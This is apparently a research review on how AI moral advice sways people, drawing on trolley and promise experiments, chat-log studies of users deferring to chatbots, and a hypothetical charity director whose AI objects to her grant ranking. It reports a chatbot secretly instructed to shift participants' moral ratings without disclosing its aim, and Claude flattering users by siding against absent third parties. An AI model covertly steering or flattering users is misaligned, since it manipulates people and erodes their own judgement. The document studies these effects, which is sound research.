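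Participants in the third experiment gave the AI's advice little weight. The first two groups began at about 25 on the generous side of the scale, 75 points from the selfish end, and shifted 7 points after the advice. If the recommendation is treated as advice to move all the way to the selfish end, they gave it about 9 per cent of the weight. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) cites earlier research in which people typically gave other people's advice a weight of 20 to 30 per cent. Much of that research was about estimates and forecasts, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that participants replaced their own judgement with AdviceAI's. After the advice, the average answer in both groups still favoured keeping the promise.

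Some people may still defer completely, though, even if the typical participant does not. In the second experiment, selfish advice changed answers by 22 points on average, with a standard deviation of 27. A spread that wide suggests that many people hardly changed their answers while a few changed them a lot. Those few may have been deferring in the sense that worries Hills and Howell.

### The same question on a footbridge

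Earlier experiments used a more extreme dilemma and found much larger effects. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023). It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed its answers to people in the United States who had to judge one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, they could divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five. In the other, they could stop it only by pushing a stranger off a bridge.

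The advice changed judgements in both versions, whether or not people knew it came from ChatGPT. In the bridge version, it reversed the majority view. Yet 80 per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without it. They seem to have been mistaken, because the judgements they said they would have made still depended on which advice they had read. Only 67 per cent thought the other participants would have made the same judgement without the advice.

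The analysis covered only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because the researchers had planned to exclude anyone who couldn't afterwards identify both the adviser and its advice. Those who remained had paid attention, so the effect may be smaller among everyone who sees a chatbot's answer.

In May 2023 the same researchers tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were what influenced people's judgments. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), a preprint, reports the results. This time 1,269 people judged the bridge dilemma, some after reading ChatGPT's advice with its argument and others after reading the same advice without the argument. The table shows how many in each group thought it right to push the stranger.

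| Named adviser | Argument included? | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| A moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| A moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

People found the advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but they followed it no more often. With ChatGPT as the named adviser, the gap between the two kinds of advice was 43 percentage points with an argument and 54 without. This is better evidence than the laptop experiment that an argument can add little, because an argument that made the advice more persuasive would have widened the gap.

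Krügel and colleagues think that people in a painful dilemma take whatever advice they get because it relieves them of the choice, and justify doing so to themselves afterwards. Their evidence comes from the people who followed the advice. Those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave their adviser less moral authority than those who thought it came from a moral adviser, but rated the identical advice as more plausible. On this reading, followers of ChatGPT couldn't justify their choice by the adviser's authority, so they persuaded themselves that the advice was sensible.

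A simpler explanation is that people who doubt a chatbot's authority may follow its advice only when they already find it plausible. The followers of ChatGPT would then include fewer people who found the advice implausible, even if nobody had rationalised anything. Assigning participants at random doesn't rule this out, because participants chose whether to follow the advice. The abstract of the published version, *Justification optional*, is more tentative than the preprint and says only that advice might offer an easy way out of a dilemma.

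The bridge and laptop experiments are also limited because both dilemmas already state the main considerations. Anyone who reads that pushing one man will save five people has the argument for pushing him, so cutting ChatGPT's version of it removes very little. Reasons should help more when they point out something the listener has missed. In Sliwa's example, Sara had not counted childcare and housework as work until a friend did. Neither experiment tested advice of that kind.

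### Whether it matters that the adviser is an AI

In several other studies, an AI's moral advice moved people about as much as a person's. Wolff found no meaningful difference in persuasive effect between the two in four studies for a doctoral dissertation, which covered both life-and-death and everyday dilemmas. Participants often revised an earlier decision when the advice opposed it, and were more likely to do so if they found the advice helpful. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found across two studies with 1,925 people that advice from ChatGPT worked much like advice from an expert. Both kinds of advice more easily influenced people who were especially afraid of making a wrong decision, and this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI. The advice did not sway every decision, and had less effect on those based on negative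 emotions.

The largest study, *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), involved 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They still tended to adjust their judgements towards the AI's advice, and did so more when it was deontological, ruling out some acts even if they would do more good. So the gap between what people say about AI advisers and how they respond to them is not limited to Britain or the United States. Perhaps people yield more readily to advice that fits the moral rules they already accept.

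*A moral Turing test* seems to show the opposite. In its experiments, people read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They agreed less with justifications they thought an AI had written, whether or not one had. But people who disliked a justification may have guessed that a machine wrote it for that reason, especially if it added up lives saved, as many people expect an AI to do. The laptop experiment avoided this problem by assigning the source label at random, and the label made little difference to persuasion.

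### Five minutes with a chatbot that only asks questions

All the advice about the laptop and the bridge was written in advance, and participants couldn't argue with it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), participants talked to a chatbot instead. The final sample of 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. Four of the conversations were about the act, and the other four were about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

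The chatbot ran on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Its secret instructions for the moral conversations were to make a participant more lenient if she had rated the act above 5 and stricter if she had rated it below 5, without revealing this aim or telling her to change her rating. It asked about her reasons, then raised considerations that supported the intended change. To make her more lenient, for example, it might ask about the pressure on the person who did it or whether the harm could be undone.

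Participants here got considerations but no explicit verdict, almost the reverse of the bare recommendation about the laptop. Their ratings still moved. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later, among the 47 people who returned. For the 26 of them who also had conversations aimed at making them stricter, the average for the acts discussed in those conversations rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Average ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations.

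The two-week result is less secure than the title suggests. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people rate the same thing again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Teng and colleagues checked for this by comparing the moral conversations with neutral ones that started from similar ratings. In the few minutes between the first two ratings, only ratings of acts that people had discussed with the persuasive chatbot changed significantly, so some immediate effect seems real. But by the follow-up, high ratings in the neutral condition had fallen as well, so it is unclear how much of the difference after two weeks was due to the chatbot. The immediate effect might also come partly from simply discussing an act, since nobody had a balanced conversation about one.

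Teng and colleagues conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, because participants found the persuasive chatbot as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. This is weak evidence, since a person could notice that a chatbot kept making excuses for the manager and still like it as much as one that chatted about cats.

If the immediate effect is real, considerations can change people's judgments without a recommendation. But hearing considerations doesn't protect people from being steered if the adviser chooses them to get a result. The participant's first rating, not any view about the act, determined which way the chatbot pushed. It could have led one person to think better of the manager and another to think worse of him, and both might have felt that they had worked the question out for themselves.

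### Advice about giving away money

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour*, Cheung (2026) asked people to make a donation decision with real consequences. Some first discussed it with an AI chatbot, some discussed it with another person, and the rest decided without discussion. The chatbots shared more facts than the human advisers, and more often stated an opinion and justified their recommendations. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but also more sycophantic. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups.

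Participants in the laptop experiment had trusted the human more, but they were comparing ChatGPT with a philosopher, and Cheung's human advisers were not presented as experts in ethics. More importantly, a preference for the AI's advice didn't lead to different behaviour. People may hold on to their own views more firmly when money is at stake. The advice may also have moved individuals in opposite directions, with some advisers encouraging people to give more and others less, so that the average stayed the same. Either way, a shift of a few points on a slider may not predict what someone will do with a laptop they have promised to an uncle.

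### People disapprove of deference but respond to advice

Surveys on moral deference give a different impression from the persuasion experiments. In Andow's 2020 study, people were less willing to count moral beliefs as knowledge when the beliefs came from testimony, and Brick's participants liked Eleanor less when she deferred about eating meat. Brick doubts that moral disagreement fully explains this, because cooks can also disagree about searing pans, yet participants didn't like Eleanor any less when she took her friend's advice about one.

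Participants may have disapproved partly because of the conclusion Eleanor reached. In both of Brick's studies, those who themselves thought eating meat was wrong were more inclined to say that she was being true to herself. People might therefore object less to deference when it leads someone to a view they share.

People also tend to deny that they defer. In the third laptop experiment, participants mostly denied that AdviceAI's recommendation was in itself a reason to change their answer, and mostly said they would have answered the same way without it. The 80 per cent in the trolley experiment said much the same. Users' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether they defer to an AI on moral questions.

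Someone can consistently think it wrong to adopt a moral view wholesale on a friend's word and still become slightly less sure of her own view when an adviser disagrees. Fritz argued, as did Lee and colleagues, that most objections to deference don't apply to becoming less sure. Many of the people who moved a few points towards selling the laptop online may only have become less sure, but those who changed their minds about pushing a man off a bridge went much further.

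### What giving reasons can still achieve

In the laptop and bridge experiments, advice persuaded people about as well without reasons as with them. This is discouraging for the hope that AI advisers can turn deference into understanding by giving reasons. People may also treat sensible-looking reasons as a sign that the advice is sound, without using them to think about the question. If so, users could mostly take an AI's word even if it always explained itself.

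But these experiments measured how far people moved their sliders, not what they understood. Suppose AdviceAI tells two people to keep the promise to the uncle, but tells only one of them that he is relying on the sale. Both move their sliders by 10 points. Now the researchers add that the uncle has bought another laptop and forgotten about the deal. Someone who has grasped the reason can see that it is now much weaker, while someone who has only the verdict can't tell whether the promise still matters. This is Hills's test of drawing conclusions in new cases, which none of these experiments used.

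Researchers could also tell participants afterwards that AdviceAI had made a mistake and now recommended the opposite. People who had deferred should change their answers back, while people who had been convinced by the reasons should be more likely to keep their new answers. If giving reasons changed the results of either test, the hope would be partly justified, even if the reasons hadn't made participants move the slider further at first.

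A person might pass both tests and still have been misled. One of Teng's participants could probably explain why she had become more lenient towards the manager, and might apply the same excuses to the next case of favouritism, but the chatbot had mentioned only what supported leniency. On Hills's account, understanding requires a correct judgement as well as the ability to explain it. The participant would therefore understand only if leniency were right, and the chatbot's instructions did not depend on whether it was.

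The explanation that tenants shouldn't pay for the normal ageing of a building would be worth having for the letting-agency manager even if a bare objection had been just as likely to make her drop the carpet charge. She could use it to judge the repainting charge a month later, but only if she had read it as a reason about buildings and tenants and not merely checked that it wasn't nonsense.

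## What chat logs show about handing moral questions to AI

In the laptop dilemma experiments, researchers gave participants the problem and then advice they had not asked for. The experiments therefore show how people respond to moral advice, but not how often they seek it. Chat logs contain the questions people chose to ask chatbots, in their own words.

### Asking for an answer or for help finding one

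In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied about 208,000 messages people sent to chatbots. They define using a model as an oracle as treating it as an authority on a subjective personal question. Their typology covers four tasks, two about what the user believes and two about what she does. For each task, they distinguish an oracle request from an alternative that leaves the judgement with her.

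| Task | Oracle request | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Making a normative judgement | Evaluator: "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator: "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Make a plan for what I should do this evening." | Strategist: "What are some options for how I could spend this evening?" |
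| Writing to someone | Ghost-writer: "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor: "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

A message counts only if it makes an explicit request. "I am feeling sad" doesn't count, even if the writer hopes for advice.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the messages into these eight roles or marked them as not applicable. Two expert annotators also labelled a sample of 219 messages. Their labels matched the model's about as often as they matched each other's, on more than 70 per cent of messages, where guessing would give about 11 per cent. One annotator also checked 100 messages that the model had marked as not applicable, and agreed on 98 of them.

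The model applies the categories about as well as people do, but the wording of a request doesn't reliably show how much judgement someone is giving up. If Ruth asks a friend "Was I unfair to my sister?", she probably wants to talk it over, not have the friend decide for her. If she types the same question into a chatbot, it counts as oracle use. The version that would count as deliberator use sounds more like an essay question than something people say to each other.

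### How common these requests are

Cheng and colleagues analysed two public collections. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT from February 2023 to May 2024, including 1.8 million in English, and ThoughtTrace contains conversations that 1,058 people had with newer models in 2026. They first removed WildChat prompts with no personal element, such as factual questions. Of the remaining prompts, 18 per cent, or about 11,000, fitted one of the eight roles. In ThoughtTrace the figure was 38 per cent.

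When people asked these personal questions, they usually wanted a direct answer about what to believe. In both collections, more than 90 per cent of requests to understand someone or make a normative judgement were oracle requests. Requests about actions were more evenly split. Oracle requests made up about 45 per cent of those about choosing what to do and slightly over half of those about writing.

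The researchers also asked people to donate their chat histories. Fifty-two Americans uploaded 140,834 messages they had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026, but shared only the messages' labels with the researchers. They were not typical users, because participants needed to have had more than 50 conversations with a chatbot and to use one regularly for personal matters. Only 52 of the 139 people who qualified finished. Oracle requests again dominated the questions about beliefs.

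The share of oracle requests in the donated histories rose steadily over the period, though not necessarily by much (its correlation with time was 0.80). People increasingly asked chatbots to make decisions and to interpret themselves or others, and less often asked them to lay out options. Cheng and colleagues do not single out an increase in requests for normative judgements. In WildChat, such requests grew as a share of personal questions, but their growth as a share of all the prompts studied was not statistically significant. So there is fairly good evidence that people increasingly ask chatbots what to do, but weaker evidence that they increasingly ask what is right. The researchers cannot fully separate changes in people's habits from changes in the models or in who uses them.

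### How many of the questions are moral

Most roles in the typology need not involve morality. Someone who lets a chatbot plan her evening has handed over a decision, but not a moral one. The evaluator role comes closest to being about morality, but it also covers predictions about the future, and some moral questions fall under other roles. Ann and Greg, for example, wanted a decision-maker when they asked an app whether to have a child.

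Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has a separate category for ethics. The company, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. Users sought personal guidance in roughly 6 per cent of these, and 76 per cent of those requests were about health, careers, relationships or personal finance. Personal finance was the smallest of these four topics, at 11 per cent. Ethics was not in the top four, so it was the main topic of at most about 1 in 150 of all the conversations.

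The true number of moral questions is probably higher. The study assigned each conversation only one topic, so a question about whether to forgive an unfaithful partner would probably count under relationships. The study also left out general requests for opinions, so Ruth's question about whether it is wrong to eat fish might not have counted as guidance.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for moral delegation in conversations on any topic. They started with 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. A smaller model screened out irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. One scale measured how far users handed over value judgements, and another how far they treated Claude as an authority. The rates below come from the paper's definitions and Anthropic's summary of the results, and those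 for mild and moderate cases are approximate.

| Level | Handing over value judgements | Treating Claude as an authority |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for its opinion on values: 1 in 70 | Defers to it as an expert in some areas: 1 in 175 |
| Moderate | Regularly asks it for verdicts, such as whether she is a good person: 1 in 210 | Regularly puts its judgement above her own: 1 in 8,500 |
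| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgement to it: 1 in 2,100 | Submits to it completely: 1 in 3,900 |

Across all three levels, about 1 conversation in 50 involved handing over value judgements to some degree. Most of these cases were mild, and people also occasionally ask friends for an opinion on values. Severe cases are rare, but at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations, the figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, would have about 48,000 a day.

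These rates are rough. When the researchers checked the model's ratings against human ones, over 95 per cent were within one level, but on a four-level scale that means a moderate case could be rated mild and still count as a match. The authority ratings look the least reliable. Severe cases were, oddly, more common than moderate ones, and in some of the flagged conversations the user made Claude call *him* "Master". Users who did defer most often treated Claude as an expert or mentor, while a smaller number addressed it as an owner or a god.

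### Verdicts on people who aren't there

In the moderate and severe cases, users almost always asked for moral verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "who is right". Sharma and colleagues found that Claude often responded by judging someone's character, for example by calling a partner manipulative or toxic, and that users rarely objected.

Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 25 per cent of the relationship conversations in its guidance study, compared with 9 per cent of guidance conversations overall. A common form of this sycophancy was to agree outright that the other person was in the wrong, although Claude had heard only one side of the dispute. A user who accepts such a verdict may be deferring to her own opinion, which the chatbot has repeated with more confidence than she had. In tests on difficult conversations, a newer model was sycophantic about half as often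 as its predecessor when giving relationship guidance.

No researcher read these conversations, so the descriptions of them need some caution. A tool called Clio grouped similar conversations and had Claude summarise each group. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the tool's summaries sometimes give the worst interpretation, partly because its instructions slightly favour descriptions that clearly identify harmful behaviour. The tool can also report problems that don't exist if a question requires it to find one in every conversation. This is less likely to affect the rates in the table, because the model could rate a conversation as "none".

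### What users think of being told

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations in which users handed over value judgements to a moderate or severe degree received a thumbs up more often than average.

Ratings fell below average when a conversation contained signs that the user had made a value judgement at odds with her own values. These low ratings are less informative than they seem, because the signs often included expressions of regret, and someone who says she regrets taking Claude's advice will naturally rate it badly. The people who leave ratings may also differ from other users. Still, the high ratings suggest that many users like getting a verdict.

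A small comparison by Cheng and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They showed 200 people pairs of responses, one that gave a judgement and one that left more of the judging to the user. People preferred the first kind, but chose the second when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. Apparently, people want a verdict even when they can tell that it helps their own thinking less.

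### How well people know their own habits

Before the 52 donors saw an analysis of their messages, Cheng and colleagues asked them which roles they used AI for most. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent one. As a group, they ranked asking for different perspectives on a moral or other normative question second among the eight roles, but it was second from last in their messages. They ranked asking AI to make a decision fourth, though it was the most common.

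Donors' mistakes mostly made their use of AI look better than it was. When an oracle role was among a donor's three most common uses, the donor left it out or ranked it in the bottom three 48 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the alternatives. Participants in the laptop and trolley experiments had also denied that the advice influenced them.

Nearly all the donors accepted the analysis as accurate, and 35 of the 52 expressed surprise. One "felt a little gross" about asking AI what to do more often than asking it for help working that out. Another attributed her requests to self-doubt and worry about doing or saying the wrong thing. Twenty-three said their overall use of AI was more than they wanted, and 25 said it was about right. Nineteen planned to rely on it less as an oracle, but the researchers did not check whether they did.

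Some of the discomfort may have come from the labels the donors saw on their messages, "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". Few adults would be proud to see most of their questions under the first. Only six said they would rather have an AI lean towards telling them what to do, while 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusions and 24 wanted an equal balance. So 30 of the 52 still wanted at least as much direction as help in thinking for themselves.

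### Who asks, and whom they think they are asking

In ThoughtTrace, oracle requests were more common among men, people under 34 and people who used AI at least once a week. The donated histories showed a similar difference by age, but with only 52 people, that difference could have been due to chance.

People also seem more willing to ask a machine for a decision than to ask a person. Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a decision they were unsure about, either with an AI or with someone they believed was another participant. Oracle requests made up 20 per cent of messages to the AI and 11 per cent of messages to the supposed person. But the supposed person was a language model posing as a participant, and its different way of talking may explain some of the gap.

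A chatbot's behaviour can affect what people ask of it. In data from a three-week study of 1,015 people, oracle requests were slightly more common among people whose chatbot either challenged them or always affirmed them (about 5.5 per cent of messages) than among those with a balanced one (4.4 per cent). With the challenging chatbot, requests for normative judgements grew over time. If the same happens at work, a manager whose AI often objects to her instructions might start asking it for moral verdicts she would once have reached herself.

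*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys of 695 US adults, conducted in March and September 2025. People who said they were more religious, or who prayed and attended services more often, reported asking chatbots for moral advice more often. This may seem surprising, because the Vatican has warned against putting artefacts in God's place, and an AI "priest" on Catholic.com lost its clerical title within two days of its launch.

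Statistically, the link was explained mainly by religious people seeking more moral advice in general, including from 13 kinds of source that were neither religious nor AI. A belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral matters explained a smaller part. The difference matters for deference because someone who asks her brother, an old teacher and a chatbot can compare three opinions and will have to think if they disagree, while someone who regards the chatbot as an authority has less reason to look further.

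The surveys cannot show that religion causes people to consult chatbots. Respondents rated how often they used the chatbot and the other sources on the same seven-point scale, so a general tendency to pick high numbers could explain part of the connection. Over half of the respondents were Christian, and the two surveys together included fewer than ten each of Muslims, Hindus and Jews. Zheng and colleagues also relied on people's own reports of how often they asked, and the donors' mistakes suggest that such reports can be far off.

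### What happens after the answer

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot whether she was unfair to her sister. It says yes, because she had promised to visit, and Ruth closes the window. She may have adopted the verdict or decided that the chatbot knows nothing about her sister, and the log would look the same either way. It would also look the same if the answer had helped her indirectly. Cheng and colleagues cite research on coin flips in which people's reactions to the outcome reflected what they already preferred. Similarly, Ann and Greg, who were hoping for a different answer from their app, could have learned from their disappointment how much they wanted a child.

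If Ruth replies "you're right", that is some evidence that she accepted the verdict, but not that she understood it. She might have recognised that a promise matters, or just assumed that the chatbot knew best. A longer record could help to tell these apart. If the letting-agency manager asked about the carpets in May and the repainting in June, her second question would suggest that she had not grasped the reason she was given for the first answer. But neither study can show whether regular users lose moral skill, because Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, and Cheng and colleagues classified what people asked, not what they did with the replies.

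In their main sample, Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user had clearly made a value judgement that went against their own values. They warn against taking comfort from this, because they could detect such a case only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. A woman who gradually adopted Claude's low opinion of her husband might never notice that it had not been her own. The researchers also test only whether a judgement fits the user's values, so even perfect detection would not show whether her new opinion was correct.

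Studies of other tasks are more reassuring, but their findings may not apply to moral questions. Anthropic reports that a Stanford group examined about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 and found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of them. They usually adapted what Claude produced instead of using it word for word. A conversation can show how someone changed a letter, but not which parts of a moral verdict she privately rejected.

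What people would have done without the chatbot also matters. In Anthropic's guidance study, 22 per cent of people mentioned having turned to other sources of support, such as friends, family or professionals. The transcripts do not show whom the rest would have asked. A user who takes a chatbot's word instead of a wise friend's has probably lost something, but one with nobody to ask might otherwise have acted on her first angry thought.

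## A charity director's AI objects to her instruction: verdict, explanation or questions

The people in the chat logs chose to ask a chatbot their questions. An AI system that works for someone may also object to her instruction without being asked for its opinion, as the letting-agency manager's AI did. It can give her only its verdict, add its reasons, or ask questions that lead her to examine her own view.

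Suppose Helen directs a charity that gives £500 grants to families in hardship. She has 30 applications and enough money for 12 grants, and she tells her AI to rank the applicants by how moving their stories are. Tom has written three pages about his wife's death and would like to replace his daughter's old bed. Grace has written two lines, saying that her boiler broke in November and that she has a baby. Helen and the AI agree on the facts, including that Tom's letter is more moving and that Grace's family will suffer more without the money. Helen thinks giving should come from the heart, so the most moving stories should come first. The AI thinks the grants should go to the families who need them most.

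A month later, a trustee suggests to Helen that they interview applicants by phone and favour those who sound most grateful. Someone else suggests inviting the applicant with the most moving story to speak at the fundraising dinner. The AI's objection applies to the phone interviews, because sounding grateful is no more a sign of need than writing well, but not to the dinner, where the speaker's job is to move people.

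| Design | The AI's reply about the grants | What Helen could explain afterwards | What she could do a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "I don't think you should rank them by their stories. You should rank them by need." | That the AI objected, and why she trusts it | Very little. She might accept the phone interviews because they don't involve stories, and turn down the speaker because he has one. |
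| Verdict with reasons | "You should rank them by need. The grants are meant to relieve hardship, and Grace's family is in more hardship than Tom's. Ranking by stories favours people who write well." | Why need should decide, if she has taken the reasons in. Otherwise she can only repeat them. | Reject the phone interviews and accept the speaker, if she sees that it depends on what each choice is for |
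| Questions | "What do you want the grants to do? If a friend who writes well had filled in Grace's form, would Grace have a stronger claim?" | Whatever reason she has found for herself | The same, if she has worked out why need matters |

These are predictions, and they assume that Helen could not have supplied the reasons herself. On Hills's account, she understands only if she can explain the correct judgement and reach correct ones in similar cases. Questions may not give her that understanding. She might reply that a well-written form does strengthen Grace's claim because it shows that Grace took trouble over it, and so keep her view after examining it.

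### Advice based on Helen's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose a system that gives verdicts based on the user's own values. They begin with everyday failures. Someone who cares about the environment throws a cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of, and another person who cares about animals chooses eggs by the picture on the box.

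Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would first learn what the user cares about, from criteria she enters or from her answers to its questions. It would then gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best fits those criteria, or rank several options. They model it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. But the advisor's verdicts are conditional, since it tells the user what she ought to do if these are her principles.

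Suppose Helen said when she set the system up that grants should go where hardship is worst. The AI would then be objecting that she is falling short of her own standard, perhaps because Tom's letter made her cry. Landes and colleagues mention a similar failing, in which someone gives to a charity in his own country because its causes move him, although the money would do more good elsewhere. Helen would be deferring only about how to apply her values, which Howell calls derivative deference. She would already know part of the explanation, because she supplied the value herself.

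If Helen had instead told the system that moving stories matter most, it would have put Tom first without objecting. Giubilini and Savulescu would let moral experts add filters that limit which values the system accepts, but their examples are basic prohibitions, such as those against killing and stealing, which don't cover sentimental grants. So their advisor can help Helen live by her values but can't tell her they are mistaken. It could agree with the AI here only if she had already accepted that need matters.

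Giubilini and Savulescu expect surprising advice to make some users reconsider. In their example, the AI advises a user who has chosen utilitarian principles to give away most of her income. She might decide to give a third instead of a half, or conclude that utilitarianism asks too much. Lara (2021) is less hopeful in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, arguing that users can accept or reject a recommendation without understanding how it follows from their values, and that they are unlikely to revise values that a seemingly reliable machine is using. He notes that Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, who proposed an earlier version of the adviser, admitted that it might encourage deference more than deep reflection.

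Which of them is right probably depends on whether the advice surprises the user. Helen would have something to think about if she learned from the system that her ranking contradicted her own principle, but not if her stated values and her feelings both favoured Tom.

What she typed in may also be a poor guide to what she values. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann, Voinea and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, point out that people's values often change and are not all explicit. Helen might have entered "help those in greatest need" because that is what charities usually say.

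### An assistant that asks questions

The AI could also have ranked the applicants by need and left Helen to sign the list. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argue against leaving moral decisions to machines in this way. They think moral progress depends on people disagreeing, and that a machine that settled moral questions would lock in the views of its time. One built in the nineteenth century might have preserved that century's views about slavery and the role of women.

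They also doubt that a computer could respond to morally relevant facts that nobody had specified in advance. They imagine a man about to boil some unfamiliar animals that look like mussels, when the animals speak to him. He might stop, but they think a computer would continue to treat the animals as mussels. This argument is much less convincing now, because a current language model would very probably treat the animals' speech as a reason not to boil them. Their worry about moral progress doesn't depend on this argument.

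Lara and Deckers propose an assistant modelled on Socrates, who questioned people about their beliefs instead of telling them what to think. The user suggests an answer, and the assistant checks her facts, asks what she means by her terms, looks for contradictions and warns her about possible biases. Landes and colleagues quote some of its questions, including "What makes you think that?" and "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?"

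Lara later developed this into a design called SocrAI, which would also help users imagine how other people think and feel. It might ask Helen to picture Grace filling in the form. SocrAI is meant to teach users to decide well on their own, so if it worked, Helen would not need to ask about the phone interviews.

Landes and colleagues distinguish authority machines, whose advice users are meant to follow, from inspiration machines, whose output helps users make up their own minds. They think Socratic designs are the most promising, but they don't simply recommend questions over statements. A question such as "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can work as an instruction. The statement that eating steak is right because it will give the user the most pleasure openly gives a common reason, and she can ask herself whether it is a good one.

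On this view, the reply with reasons could be as good for Helen as the one with questions, provided she examines the reasons. The questions would fail if she took them as a polite reprimand.

Helen also has to think the AI is worth listening to. Landes and colleagues describe a researcher, Sonja, who laughs when a colleague jokingly questions her statistics, as he usually does, but has good reason to check her work when a statistician asks the same question. If Helen thinks the AI knows nothing about charities, she will ignore its questions. If she thinks it is always right, she may just try to guess what it would answer. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that building a machine that avoids both problems would take a lot of work.

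### Would Helen lose the ability to judge?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned that people may lose moral skills if machines do their moral thinking for them. Landes and colleagues explain that, in her view, acting well requires practice and careful attention to what matters in each situation. They think moral skills are valuable in themselves, so becoming a better cook or driver could not make up for losing them.

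Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman have a similar worry, even about an AI that makes no mistakes. Jinglong Yang (2026), in a paper also called *Against Moral Deference*, describes it as a worry about phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. If the AI settled every round of grants, the families might do better, but Helen would get less practice at judging. She might also get worse at dealing with a grieving colleague or a dishonest trustee, which takes the same judgement.

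The grants are meant to help families, so if the AI ranks applicants better than Helen does, it is hard to justify leaving a baby in a cold house so that she can practise moral judgment. This is a strong argument for deferring to the AI in a single round of grants. But over several years the charity also needs someone who can notice when the AI's rankings go wrong, and Helen can't do that if she has stopped judging applications.

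One proposed compromise is for people to reason for themselves as far as possible while heeding a system that is clearly a better judge. Helen could choose her 12 families before seeing the AI's list, then look into each difference between the two lists. Yang likewise thinks people can learn from their disagreements with AI systems.

If Helen knew that the AI's list was right, making her own wouldn't improve the result, and she would do it only for practice. If she and the AI still disagree after she has heard its reasons, and she follows its list without seeing why it is better, she is deferring. So the compromise would reduce deference but not eliminate it, and she would at least have thought about the question first.

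Yang is optimistic that people will keep the final say. AI systems can't bear moral responsibility, so Yang thinks people have a decisive incentive not to hand over moral authority to them. But responsibility doesn't always make people careful. Landes and colleagues point out that lawyers have filed briefs written by language models without checking them, although they are responsible for what they file.

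For direct evidence of lost skill, Landes and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot, which linked habitual use of satellite navigation to worse spatial memory when people had to navigate by themselves. They also cite research in which professional players of the board game Go improved after seeing how AI programs played. The difference may be that the Go players still had to choose their own moves, while a driver can follow directions without thinking about the route. This is encouraging for designs that leave the decision to Helen, but neither study measured moral judgement, and the chat logs don't show whether users' judgement declines.

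Such a decline would be harder to measure in ethics than in navigation. A researcher can see whether a driver reaches the right street, but people disagree about which moral answers are right. Helen's decisions might also improve while her own judgement stayed the same. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's similar point that AI more easily lets people act as if they had some special form of intelligence than it truly enhances their minds. A fair test would therefore have to look at how Helen decides without the AI.

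### Questions can steer too

The AI could instead have asked Helen, "Tom trusted you with the worst year of his life. Doesn't that deserve a response? Would you want a points system to decide who gets help?" These questions would probably have made her more confident about ranking by stories. Anyone choosing between them and the questions about Grace's form must have some view about whether help should be given according to need. Teng and colleagues' chatbot steered people in a similar way.

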